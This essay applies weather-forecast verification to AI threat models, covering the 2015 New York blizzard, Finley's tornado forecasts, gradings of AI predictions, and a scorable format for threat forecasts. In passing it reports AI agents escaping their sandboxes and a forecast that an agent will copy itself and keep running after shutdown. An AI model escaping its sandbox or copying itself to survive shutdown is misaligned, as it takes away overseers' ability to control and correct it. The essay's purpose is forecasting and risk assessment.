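# Scoring AI threat models that get the mechanism right but the magnitude wrong

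## AI threat models as forecasts, and why yes/no grading fails

An AI threat model describes how an AI system could lead to harm, from the first cause through the intermediate events to the resulting damage. Companies, governments and researchers use these models to decide which dangers to prepare for, so it matters whether the models turn out to be right. Often the predicted kind of event occurs, but on a far smaller scale or without the effects that made people worry about it. Weather forecasters have graded results like these since the nineteenth century. They call this forecast verification, and many of its tools can also be applied to warnings about AI.

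Snow forecasts show the difficulty most clearly because snowfall is easy to measure. In late January 2015, the US National Weather Service forecast 20 to 30 inches for New York City, and officials shut the subway and the roads before the heavy snow began. Central Park got 9.8 inches, according to Weather Gamut's *First Major Winter Storm of 2015 in NYC* (2015). The storm did bring heavy snow elsewhere. *Where did the snow go?* (Borenstein and Mulvihill, 2015) reported more than 2 feet on Long Island and in Massachusetts, and Insurance Journal (2015) reported 24 inches at Mattituck, only 85 miles east of Central Park. The storm had passed 50 to 100 miles east of its predicted track (estimates differ), which left New York on its sharp western edge.

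Within a day people were grading the same forecast in opposite ways. Gary Szatkowski, a Weather Service forecaster in New Jersey, apologised for it on Twitter. CBS News headlined its report *Blizzard 2015: How did the forecasts get it so wrong?*, but the report quotes Keith Seitter of the American Meteorological Society calling it "a really good forecast in many, many ways". Seitter lived in Boston, where the forecast had been accurate. The New York Times titled its article *Snowstorm's Forecast Was Mostly Right* (2015).

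The plain warning also didn't show how uncertain the forecast had been. ECMWF, the European forecasting centre, runs about fifty simulations of the same weather and counts how many produce a given result. On 25 January, that method put New York's chance of getting roughly a foot of snow or more at over 80%. As newer runs moved the storm east, the figure fell to 60% and then 40%. It is hard to call a forecaster wrong for giving a 40% chance to something that doesn't happen.

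### The parts of a threat model

Writers on AI safety use the term "threat model" fairly loosely. The *threat models* entry on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of this discussion, describes one as a story of how a particular risk plays out. It also gives a stricter definition from the researcher Rohin Shah, which combines an account of how people come to build AGI (artificial general intelligence) with an account of how AGI leads to existential catastrophe. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* defines a catastrophic threat model as a rigorous exploration of particular mechanisms that could lead to catastrophe. Shah's definition and the polycrisis paper's both end in catastrophe, so they give a grader little guidance when harm occurs but falls well short of that.

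Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) treat AI risk modelling as two jobs done together, mapping the causal path from hazard to harm and estimating how likely and severe each path is. This split is more useful than yes/no grading because a forecast can get the mapping right and the severity wrong.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in a public essay that AI could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months, according to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026). The *mechanism* is the kind of event, whatever its size. In this warning, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) get onto computers that nobody gave them permission to use. The *magnitude* is the size of the event on a stated scale, in this case the whole internet. The *consequence* is the further effect on people, which a grader might fill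 in as hospitals and banks losing their networks.

### Two verdicts on a half-right warning

That essay came out during a month of loud argument. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. The argument had some basis in actual events. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) counted three major incidents in which agents had escaped their "sandboxes", the closed software environments where developers run them, but nobody had lost access to the internet.

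On one reading, the incidents confirm the mechanism and worse may follow. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) concluded from the reports that people should be afraid and regulate aggressively. The best argument for this reading is that sceptics found the mechanism the hardest part to believe. Three escapes should change the mind of anyone who thought that agents would never leave their sandboxes, and large accidents of any kind tend to follow small ones. In the polycrisis paper's threat model, moderate harms such as disinformation and concentrated wealth come first, then make one another worse until together they amount to a catastrophe.

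An example with made-up figures shows how far the argument goes. Suppose a reader gives a 50% chance to *contained* (agents stay in their sandboxes), 40% to *minor* (some get out, but the incidents stay small) and 10% to *growing* (some get out, and later incidents become catastrophic). The reader also thinks that a handful of small escapes by September 2026 had a 5% chance if *contained* was true and a 90% chance on either of the other views. After the escapes, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, moves the three to about 5%, 76% and 19%. The probability of catastrophe has nearly doubled, so Futrelle's side has a point. But *minor* is still four times as likely as *growing*, because both led the reader to expect the same small escapes. Any figures that give those two views the same chance of small escapes will leave the ratio between them unchanged.

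The opposite verdict is that the harm did not come and the warning was a false alarm. Even Pull the Plug, a group that campaigns against AI's harms, has published this view. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the group, Jones (2026) reviewed years of alarms about lost jobs and lost control and concluded, "None of that has come to pass." The political scientist John Mueller (2026) drew on a longer record in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*. He lists eminent people who predicted ruin, from the British prime minister who expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation to Hans Morgenthau, who in 1979 saw the world moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, takes a position in between, accepting that AI already does harm and carries real risks but rejecting the claims about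 extinction.

This verdict is persuasive because the predicted size was the reason anyone listened. Few newspapers would have reported a prediction that some software agents would misbehave in a handful of incidents. If someone asked for drastic measures because they expected a catastrophe, it seems a bit unfair for them to claim credit when only a nuisance follows. Overstated forecasts can also make people distrust the next warning. After the New York storm, Irwin Redlener, a disaster-preparedness expert at Columbia University, worried about people becoming so cynical that they stop heeding warnings at all.

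Still, some of these claims have been judged false alarms too early. Hubinger's decade runs to 2036, and Amodei's twelve months run to September 2027. Mueller's first example is also hard to grade. The next war came and killed tens of millions of people, but armies made almost no use of gas in it and European civilisation survived. Whether the prediction failed or was half right depends on what the grader counts as the event, and the same problem arises in the dispute about AI.

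### What verification measures

JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, the reference page of an international working group of meteorologists, describes verification as assessing a forecast's quality by comparing it with what occurred. It uses Allan Murphy's division of forecast "goodness" into consistency (whether the forecast matches what the forecaster believes), quality (whether it matches what happened) and value (whether it helps someone decide better). A forecast can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality but almost no value.

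Distinguishing a forecast's quality from its value resolves some of the dispute over New York. Ryan Maue, a private meteorologist, said that the Weather Service had "blown" the forecast for the city. Louis Uccellini, the service's director, called it "the right forecast decision to make", because he would rather warn too much than too little and because the closures had sped up the recovery. Maue was judging the forecast's quality and Uccellini its value, so both could be right. Arguments over AI warnings mix the two in the same way when one side says the event didn't happen and the other replies that the precautions were sensible.

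A grader needs a *scoring function* to measure quality. Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2022), in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, define it as a rule that assigns each forecast a penalty by comparing it with the observation, so lower scores are better. The rule should also reward forecasters for following the service's instructions. Suppose the instruction is "warn whenever the chance of a tornado is above 10%", and each wrong forecast gets one penalty point. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% expects 0.7 points from warning and 0.3 from not warning, so the score favours not warning even though the instruction calls for a warning. If a missed tornado instead gets 9 points and a needless warning gets 1, the expected penalty is 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 points for not warning and 0.7 for warning. The two expected penalties are then equal when the chance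 is exactly 10%, the threshold in the instruction.

A score of this kind is *consistent* with the instruction, meaning that forecasters expect to score best when they follow the instruction according to their real beliefs. When forecasts are probabilities, statisticians call such a score *proper*. Wilson explains in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* that forecasters cannot improve their results on a strictly proper score by systematically departing from their own judgement.

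Two more terms keep easy forecasts from looking clever. The *base rate* is how often the event happens in the relevant set of cases. *Skill* is how much better a forecast does than some reference forecast that takes no talent, such as guessing at random or always predicting the usual weather:

skill = (score − reference score) / (perfect score − reference score)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, one as good as the reference has a skill of 0, and a worse one has a negative skill.

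### Finley's tornadoes

In 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, issued tornado forecasts, generally twice a day, for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Meteorologists still use his forecasts as a teaching example. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) arranges the results for March to May in a two-by-two table, with the forecasts in the rows and the weather in the columns.

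| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tornado forecast** | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
| **No tornado forecast** | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (correct negatives) | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley counted the correct forecasts in both rows and got 28 + 2,680 = 2,708 out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out a "serious fallacy" in this. Tornadoes were so rare that someone who forecast "no tornado" all 2,803 times, without looking at a weather map, would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%, and made 51 errors to Finley's 95. With that forecast as the reference, Finley's skill on percentage correct is (2,708 − 2,752) / (2,803 − 2,752), or about −0.86.

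A forecaster who never predicts a tornado is useless to people who need tornado warnings. Percentage correct doesn't show this because the 2,680 correct negatives far outnumber all the other forecasts in the table. Three other scores leave out the correct negatives.

| Score | Formula | Finley | Easiest way to a good score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of detection | hits / (hits + misses) | 28/51 = 0.55 | Always warn |
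| False alarm ratio | false alarms / (hits + false alarms) | 72/100 = 0.72 | Never warn |
| Critical success index | hits / (hits + misses + false alarms) | 28/123 = 0.23 | Warn above a chance that shifts with one's own record |

Finley predicted a little over half of the tornadoes, and nearly three in four of his alarms were false. On the critical success index, which Gilbert proposed under another name, he scores well above the 0 that a forecaster would get by never warning.

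These figures also show some skill if the reference is instead a random forecaster. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the “Odds Ratio” for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, calculated that a random forecaster making the same number of tornado forecasts would have had about 2 hits, against Finley's 28. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, gives a 36% improvement in accuracy over chance. Whether Finley had skill depends on the reference forecast and the score, which is a good reason for a grader to choose both in advance.

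The last column of the table comes from Taggart and colleagues, who asked what forecasters would do if they tried to do as well as possible on each score. The oddest result is for the critical success index, on which a forecaster does best by warning whenever the chance of the event exceeds hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms). With Finley's record, that threshold is 28/151, or about 19%. The threshold rises with the forecaster's skill, so the public can't rely on a warning to mean the same chance from every forecaster.

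The false alarm *ratio* and false alarm *rate* are easy to confuse, and they can make the same 72 false alarms look bad or good. The ratio is the share of Finley's warnings that came to nothing, which was 72%. The rate is the share of quiet occasions on which he warned anyway, which was 72/2,752, or 2.6%.

Stephenson illustrates false alarms with the tale of the boy who cried wolf, which critics of AI warnings also like. In the second half of the tale, the wolf comes and nobody believes the boy. Stephenson notes that failing to forecast a tornado usually does more damage than forecasting one that never appears. A list of failed prophecies like Mueller's fills only one of the table's four cells, the one for false alarms. To say how much a typical prophecy of disaster is worth, one would also have to count the warnings that came true and the disasters that nobody foresaw. The record can't help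 at all with extinction, since nobody would survive to record a correct warning.

### One warning, several cells

Every score so far is calculated from the four counts, but someone first had to decide what counted as a tornado forecast and what counted as a tornado. Finley described conditions as "favorable for tornadoes" or "unfavorable" to them, but graded these as forecasts of tornadoes and no tornadoes, which is a stronger claim. A single funnel-shaped cloud clearly inside the district counted as a hit, but one just over the boundary did not. H. A. Hazen complained in 1887 that this ignored how far outside the district a tornado had struck and how many there had been. Another critic, Curtis, regraded a later batch of Finley's forecasts, from June 1885. They scored 0.21 on the critical success index when graded district by district, and 0.40 when he also counted neighbouring districts.

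For AI warnings, the boundary that matters most is size. Suppose that by September 2027 there have been several more sandbox escapes but nothing resembling a takeover of the internet. Yes/no grading would count Amodei's warning as a plain "yes" and compare it with a sceptic's "no".

| What the grader counts as the event | Did it happen? | The warner | The sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent gets out of its sandbox and onto outside computers | Yes | Hit | Miss |
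| AI agents take over the internet | No | False alarm | Correct negative |

The facts are the same in both rows. Futrelle's verdict belongs to the first row and Jones's to the second, and neither is necessarily mistaken.

Even the plain "yes" is a generous reading, since Amodei wrote "could". Hubinger's "more than 10%" shows the difficulty better. If a grader converts probabilities to yes or no at 50%, it becomes a forecast of no extinction, and humanity's survival to 2036 would make it a correct negative. With a 5% cutoff, the same survival would make it a false alarm. The word used for the mechanism can also change the result. Techdirt objects to calling the agents "rogue" because the word treats software as a person and obscures what happened, and a grader who required an actual rebellion might find that no event had taken place. Wilson's rule for rainfall is to state the predicted quantity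 completely before the event, so that nobody can reinterpret the forecast afterwards. That would prevent most of these disputes, but a single yes/no event still wouldn't record how big the outcome was.

The snow forecasts show why a cleverer yes/no formula doesn't help. The Weather Service predicted 20 to 30 inches in New York while The Weather Channel predicted 12 to 18, and 9.8 inches fell in Central Park. If the event is "at least 12 inches in Central Park", both forecasts are false alarms, although the low end of The Weather Channel's range was about 2 inches too high and the Weather Service's was about 10 inches too high. With a threshold of 6 inches, both are hits. With a threshold of 20, the Weather Service has a false alarm and The Weather Channel has a correct negative. Every yes/no score is calculated from the four counts in the two-by-two table, and those counts don't record how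 many inches off a forecast was. Meteorologists call it an "overestimate" when a real storm is forecast too large, but the table has no cell for that.

Asking about several sizes at once does help. According to the working group's reference page, a grader can turn a forecast over any number of ordered categories into a series of yes/no questions, one for each boundary between them. Later meteorologists built penalty tables on that idea. As early as 1889, H. H. Clayton objected that Gilbert's measures ignored the size of an error when a forecast dealt with several degrees of intensity. Clayton drew up a larger table for the Blue Hill Observatory in Massachusetts, with separate columns for fair weather, cloud, light rain, rain, heavy rain and snow. Heavy rain fell on one occasion in the three months it covers, and the forecast for that occasion was "rain". That forecast would count as a hit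 in a table of rain against no rain, but as a miss in a table of heavy rain against everything else.

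## How AI predictions have been graded so far

People who grade AI predictions usually use fewer than the six columns in Clayton's weather table. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual survey of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later as hits, partials or misses. It leaves the original wording unchanged and gives a one-line reason for each verdict so that readers can dispute it. Of the 69 predictions graded so far, made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partials and 23 were misses. The score is 48% if only hits count, or 57% if each partial earns half a point.

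A prediction can be graded "partial" because the event happened but its size was wrong, because the trend appeared at a different company than predicted, or because the outcome approached a threshold without crossing it. All of these earn half a point, so the score doesn't distinguish between them. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists every verdict and includes some good examples of these differences.

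| Year | Prediction | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A Google breakthrough in quantum computing leads to at least 5 new startups in quantum machine learning | The breakthrough came, with about 4 startups | Partial |
| 2022 | Nvidia announces a strategic relationship with an organisation focused on AGI | Nvidia invested in several | Partial |
| 2021 | The market value of ASML, which makes chip-making machines, reaches $500 billion | About $165 billion | Miss |
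| 2021 | Small image-recognition models match the record with 10 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) | They almost matched it with about 5 times fewer | Hit |
| 2022 | Over $100 million goes to organisations working on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) | Anthropic alone raised up to $4 billion | Hit |

The quantum prediction was slightly too high and the Nvidia prediction was, if anything, too low. Each earned half a point, so the average doesn't show whether the authors tend to predict too much or too little. The scores also hide the size of an error. The ASML prediction scored 0 because the company reached only a third of the predicted value, and it would have scored the same if the company had gone bankrupt. The alignment prediction scored 1 for exceeding its threshold by a factor of up to forty, and the image-recognition prediction also scored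 1 although it fell short on both of its conditions.

Borderline grades also depend a lot on the grader, and the authors tell readers to treat partials with suspicion. In 2024 they gave a partial to the prediction that a generative AI company would face an investigation over misuse in the US election, explaining, "Not yet, but there's still time." That year they gave a miss to the prediction that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model, with the similar explanation "Not quite yet".

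Yearly totals lose even more information. The 2018 predictions produced three hits, one partial and four misses, and the 2025 predictions produced two hits, five partials and three misses. If partials get half credit, the two years score 44% and 45%, although half of the 2025 predictions came partly true and only one of the 2018 predictions did. One of the 2025 partials said that opposition to data centres would take the US by storm and sway some of the 2026 elections. The opposition did become a campaign issue, but the State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* (2026) explains that the grade was partial because the forecast also called for an effect on the results. The mechanism had appeared but its consequence was still unsettled, whereas the startup forecast was off only in the count, with four instead of five.

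The authors say a coin toss is the wrong comparison for their hit rate because most of their predictions are about unusual events. They add that predicting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing", which is close to Gilbert's complaint about Finley's tornado forecasts. But they don't offer a reference forecast of their own, so their skill can't be calculated. They attribute most of their misses to timing. For example, they predicted in 2018 that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become part of the US-China trade war. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls.

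### AI 2027 and the pace of progress

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to measure directly how far events lag behind a forecast. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over coding and then become superintelligent during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the first part of the scenario with what happened by the end of 2025. It scores quantitative predictions with a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means that progress matches the scenario's pace and 0.5 means that it is half as fast.

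OpenAI, for example, was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion in June 2025, two or three months later, but OpenAI reached that figure in October, after six or seven months. Dividing the predicted time by the actual time gives between 30% and 50%, depending on the exact dates. One of the scenario's authors put it at 44% in a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts.

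The authors then combined the results for 15 separate predictions. The mean was 75% and the median was 84%. However, seven of the predictions are about computing power, which mostly grew on schedule, and the authors didn't want one subject to count for nearly half of the grade. They grouped the predictions into categories and combined those instead, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the method, and they settled on roughly 65% overall. At that pace, the takeoff that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

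The clearest shortfall was on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The scenario started from a score of 72% and predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, which is 10.5 points lower than predicted. The models reached 88% of the predicted score but made only 19% of the predicted gain (2.5 of 13 points), so the miss looks much worse when measured by gain. By contrast, OpenAI's annualised revenue (the current rate, scaled up to a full year) was about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.

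A multiplier can also be wrong because its starting point was wrong. The project gave a pace of only 17% for "uplift", which is how much AI speeds up research on AI software. Second Thoughts took this to mean that uplift had reached 17% of the predicted level. One of the scenario's authors replied that they had since lowered their estimate of what uplift was in early 2025, which shifted the whole line down but left its slope about the same. In a made-up example, the scenario has uplift rising from 1.3 to 1.6, but it actually rises from 1.1 to 1.35. The gain is then 0.05 out of an expected 0.3 (17%) when measured from the scenario's starting point, but 0.25 (83%) when measured from the real one.

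The multiplier records the size of a shortfall, which half credit doesn't, but it treats every shortfall as a delay. That is reasonable for a benchmark score that people expect to keep rising, and less reasonable for a wave of AI-assisted fraud that reaches a tenth of its predicted size, because the fraud may or may not grow further.

The project graded the scenario's descriptions of events much more loosely. It quoted each passage and added comments such as "seems correct" or "fairly accurate". Most of the 2025 predictions about danger are in this group. In the scenario, AI becomes a good hacker and can give terrorists substantial help designing bioweapons. The project judged the bioweapons part "on track" because OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised their models' official risk levels. A reader of the AI Futures Project post objected that Anthropic had only said it "could not rule out" the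 need for the stricter level. The reader also pointed out that the studies behind these decisions had tested help for novices, and that there was much less evidence about work in a real laboratory.

Another passage predicted that AI systems in ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The authors listed this as a possible counterexample but didn't reach a verdict. Their prediction covered only behaviour that users hadn't deliberately prompted, and this episode included both prompted and unprompted behaviour.

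### Other gradings of the same scenario

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an earlier review, graded the scenario more favorably. It found that the scenario's predictions for August 2025 had come true in September, "late by weeks, not months". However, it compared the scenario's figure for one computer-use benchmark with scores on that benchmark's successor.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its own estimate from 65% to between 70% and 90%, and used 75% in its new forecasts. The old and new estimates aren't quite comparable, because the project had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025. The project called the scenario's section on mid-2026 "more of a miss", since China had apparently not merged its AI projects as predicted.

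Their biggest error was on public attention to AI, and they wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey to measure it. In the discussion under *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forum version of the same post, a reader argued that the prediction was wrong in spirit too. One author suggested that perhaps they should have excluded this category, because public attention doesn't affect how fast AI improves. Excluding it makes sense for estimating the speed of AI progress, but would be a mistake in grading a threat model, where public reactions can be among the predicted consequences. Dropping a category after a bad result also makes any grade harder to trust.

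The *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) covers 53 of the scenario's predictions. Its author, who has no connection to the project, uses AI agents to collect evidence and approves each status change by hand. In April 2026, the tracker listed 14 predictions as confirmed, 3 as ahead, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. The first three groups make up 51% of all the predictions, or 61% of those that can be tested. Most of the labels describe timing. There is no separate label for a prediction that has come true on a small scale, which would probably be listed as "emerging".

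According to the tracker, "risks are arriving before the raw capabilities that were supposed to produce them". The main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of zero-days (software flaws the makers don't know about) roughly a year earlier than in the scenario. But finding flaws is itself a capability. It leads to harm when someone uses the flaws to break into a system, and the example doesn't include any break-ins.

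### Forecasts with probabilities

All of these graders had to decide how true a prediction was. This is easier when a forecast includes probabilities, because the grader can look up how likely the forecaster thought the actual result was. The Forecasting Research Institute collected such forecasts from June to October 2022 in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were either experts in a relevant field or *superforecasters*, people with proven records in forecasting. By mid-2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions.

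Both groups underestimated AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table gives the probabilities the groups assigned to results that later occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
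| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Jacob Steinhardt found something similar in a smaller experiment from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. The AI experts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters kept guessing too low. These errors run in the opposite direction from those in *AI 2027*, so neither record shows that AI forecasters in general expect too much or too little.

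The tournament's best case of a right mechanism with a wrong magnitude is a non-AI question, which asked how much carbon dioxide machines would remove directly from the air in 2024. The median superforecaster said 0.32 million tonnes and the median expert said 0.60 million. The machines worked but captured only 0.01 million tonnes, so the forecasts were 32 and 60 times too high. Readers can calculate those factors because the question asked for an amount. If it had asked only whether the machines would capture any carbon dioxide, both groups would have counted as correct.

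Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual participants failed to beat a simple algorithm that always predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The institute also found that the correlations between accuracy on these questions and views of long-term risk, including the risk from AI, were all close to zero.

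Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. It compared the median forecast with the result for each question instead of combining them into a single score, so the direction and size of each error are visible. The median forecast was almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks. It was too low on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks (62% against an actual 82%), and on OSWorld, which tests computer use (60% against 72.6%). It was too high on SWE-bench Verified (88% against 80.9%), where the best score was still below what *AI 2027* had expected by the middle of the year.

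Survey respondents made their largest dollar error on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, predicting $16 billion when the result was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even tripling the correct figure, which was at the high end of the growth many respondents expected, would have given only $19.2 billion.

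The survey's four risk questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its own official risk level in a given area. The median forecaster gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three levels rose. The fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI removed that category from its framework. Company ratings have two weaknesses as a way to grade a threat model, since the company can change them for its own reasons and they can rise without anyone being hurt.

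### Verdicts in words

Graders of *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, have mostly used words rather than numbers. The essay predicted AGI by 2027 and an arms race between the US and China. *How did Leopold do?* (2026) used Anthropic's model Claude to check the main claims against the evidence available in March 2026. It called revenue the "clearest miss", because Aschenbrenner had predicted an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026 and the highest figure so far was $60 billion. A commenter accepted the figures but replied that being off by less than a factor of two "doesn't seem that bad", especially with months still to go.

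A scorecard for the essay's second anniversary rated three of its eight major predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong one was that open-source AI models, which anyone can download, would fade, when they were only about three to six months behind the best closed models. A reader objected that the prediction was a miss but not a clear one, since open models were still behind. The grader had at least chosen a rule for such cases, which was to interpret the essay as a careful reader would have in 2024, and had said in advance what evidence would change each verdict.

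Shorter predictions are also hard to grade. *2025 in AI predictions* graded Elon Musk's claim that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" by 2025 as "mostly false", but noted that AI's uneven abilities made it difficult to judge. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviewed ten of its author's forecasts. One was that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal. The author at first thought this forecast had clearly failed, but on a second look found the case more ambiguous.

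### How few of the predictions are about harm

Most of these predictions are about what AI can do or how much money it makes. The table includes only those the graders have resolved. It leaves out the tracker because the tracker's predictions come from the same scenario as the 15 in the second row.

| Record | Resolved | About harm done with AI | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report | 69 | 2 | Research, companies, chips, investment, policy |
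| *AI 2027*, quantities for 2025 | 15 | 0 | Computing power, benchmarks, uplift, company finances |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 38 | 0 | AI progress, climate technology, biological and nuclear weapons |
| 2025 survey | 10 | 0 | Benchmarks, company risk ratings, revenue, public concern |
| *Situational Awareness*, second anniversary | 4 | 0 | Capabilities, computing power, investment, open-source models |
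| **Total** | **136** | **2** | |

One of the two is the State of AI Report's prediction about an investigation into election misuse. The other is that a cyberattack using deepfakes or AI agents would trigger the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the UN. The UN Security Council did take up AI risks in September 2026, but the report found no sign that an attack had prompted it and graded the prediction as partial. Both predictions are about how officials react. A small attack could lead to an emergency debate and a much worse one might not, so even a fully correct prediction wouldn't have shown how much harm AI had done.

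This leaves most of a threat model untested. Someone who predicts benchmark scores well has shown some understanding of the first step, where AI becomes able to do something dangerous, but not that they can predict how often people will misuse that ability or how much damage will follow. The 2025 survey gives a small reason to doubt that the skill carries over. Its forecasters did fairly well on benchmarks, but they expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

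The State of AI Report's open predictions for 2027 come closer to the subject. One is that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights (the trained parameters) of a closed model from a leading company. Another is that an AI agent will copy itself outside its environment and keep operating after someone shuts down the original. Neither specifies how much damage the event would cause. The second would come true whether the agent made one copy that ran for an hour on a forgotten server or spread to a million computers.

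## Writing a threat model as a forecast that can be scored

The self-copying prediction needs only a few additions before a grader can score its size, and the same additions work for most AI threat models. A forecaster states the mechanism, chooses a unit of harm, sets severity thresholds, fixes a date and a place, and gives a probability of exceeding each threshold. This table applies these steps to a made-up warning that "AI hackers will cripple our hospitals". Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until someone pays.

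| Part | Version that a grader can score |
|---|---|
| **Mechanism** | An AI agent carries out a ransomware attack on a hospital and chooses the steps of the break-in itself, with no person approving them |
| **Unit of harm** | Ransom, repair costs and lost revenue, in 2026 dollars, for the costliest single attack |
| **Severity thresholds** | $1 million, $10 million, $100 million, $1 billion |
| **Date and place** | Attacks in the United States that begin during 2027, judged on evidence published by 30 June 2028 |
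| **Probabilities** | Any such attack 70%; over $1 million 40%; over $10 million 15%; over $100 million 4%; over $1 billion 0.5% |
| **Consequence** | An official investigation blames such an attack for a patient's death: 5% |

The mechanism needs the most care, because it is easy to write a mechanism that can't fail. "Criminials will use AI against hospitals" would come true if one of them used a chatbot to fix the grammar in a scam email to a hospital. The version in the table fails if criminals continue to use AI only as an assistant, and it includes an instruction to check whether a person or the AI chose the steps of the break-in.

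Dollars are a suitable measure of ransomware damage, but they can hide other kinds of harm. An attack that cost $3 million and killed four patients would look small on this scale, so the table has a separate question about deaths. Another option is to combine two kinds of harm in one category. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) gives the example of a storm that counts as moderate if hailstones reach 20 mm or gusts reach 25 metres per second, and as severe if they reach 50 mm or 35 metres per second.

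Thresholds are most useful at points where people would have to act differently. In Taggart and Wilke's imaginary river town, a road floods at 3 metres, the primary school closes at 4, and a third of the residents are cut off at 6. Nobody knows the equivalent points for most AI harms. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, for risks with little data, so each threshold in the table is ten times the one before.

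Words like "major" or "substantial" are too vague to use as thresholds. Taggart and Wilke point out that when categories are poorly defined, two forecasters with identical beliefs can issue different warnings. Poor definitions also make the warnings hard to check afterwards. The UK Met Office, which warns about the impact of weather, has graded those warnings only subjectively, and a recent attempt at a more objective method ran into difficulties.

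The probabilities in the table cannot increase as the harm threshold rises, since any attack that costs over $10 million also costs over $1 million. Subtracting neighbouring probabilities gives the chance that the worst attack's cost falls between two thresholds. For example, the forecaster gives a 40% − 15% = 25% chance that the worst attack costs between $1 million and $10 million. The chance that such attacks happen but all cost $1 million or less is 70% − 40% = 30%. This is the forecaster's estimate of being right about the mechanism while the harm stays small, which yes/no grading doesn't require them to give.

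### Nested thresholds

Each probability in the table is the chance of that much harm *or more*. Taggart and Wilke call such categories nested, and they use two forecasts to show what goes wrong when categories aren't nested. Their imaginary weather service issues its lowest warning when the chance of any category reaches 10%.

| | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate categories** | | |
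| Moderate | 9% | 11% |
| Severe | 9% | 0% |
| Extreme | 9% | 0% |
| **Nested categories** | | |
| Moderate or worse | 27% | 11% |
| Severe or worse | 18% | 0% |
| Extreme | 9% | 0% |

With separate categories, forecast A leads to no warning because none of its figures reaches 10%, while forecast B leads to a yellow warning. But A is the more threatening forecast, with more than twice B's chance of at least moderate harm and a 9% chance of an extreme event that B rules out. Nested categories rank A above B because A passes 10% for both "moderate or worse" and "severe or worse".

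The problem gets worse as the categories get narrower. A forecaster could split A's 27% into nine categories of 3% each and truthfully call each one very unlikely. An AI company could do the same, perhaps without meaning to, by giving separate small probabilities to incidents with tens, hundreds and thousands of deaths.

### Carlsmith's six steps

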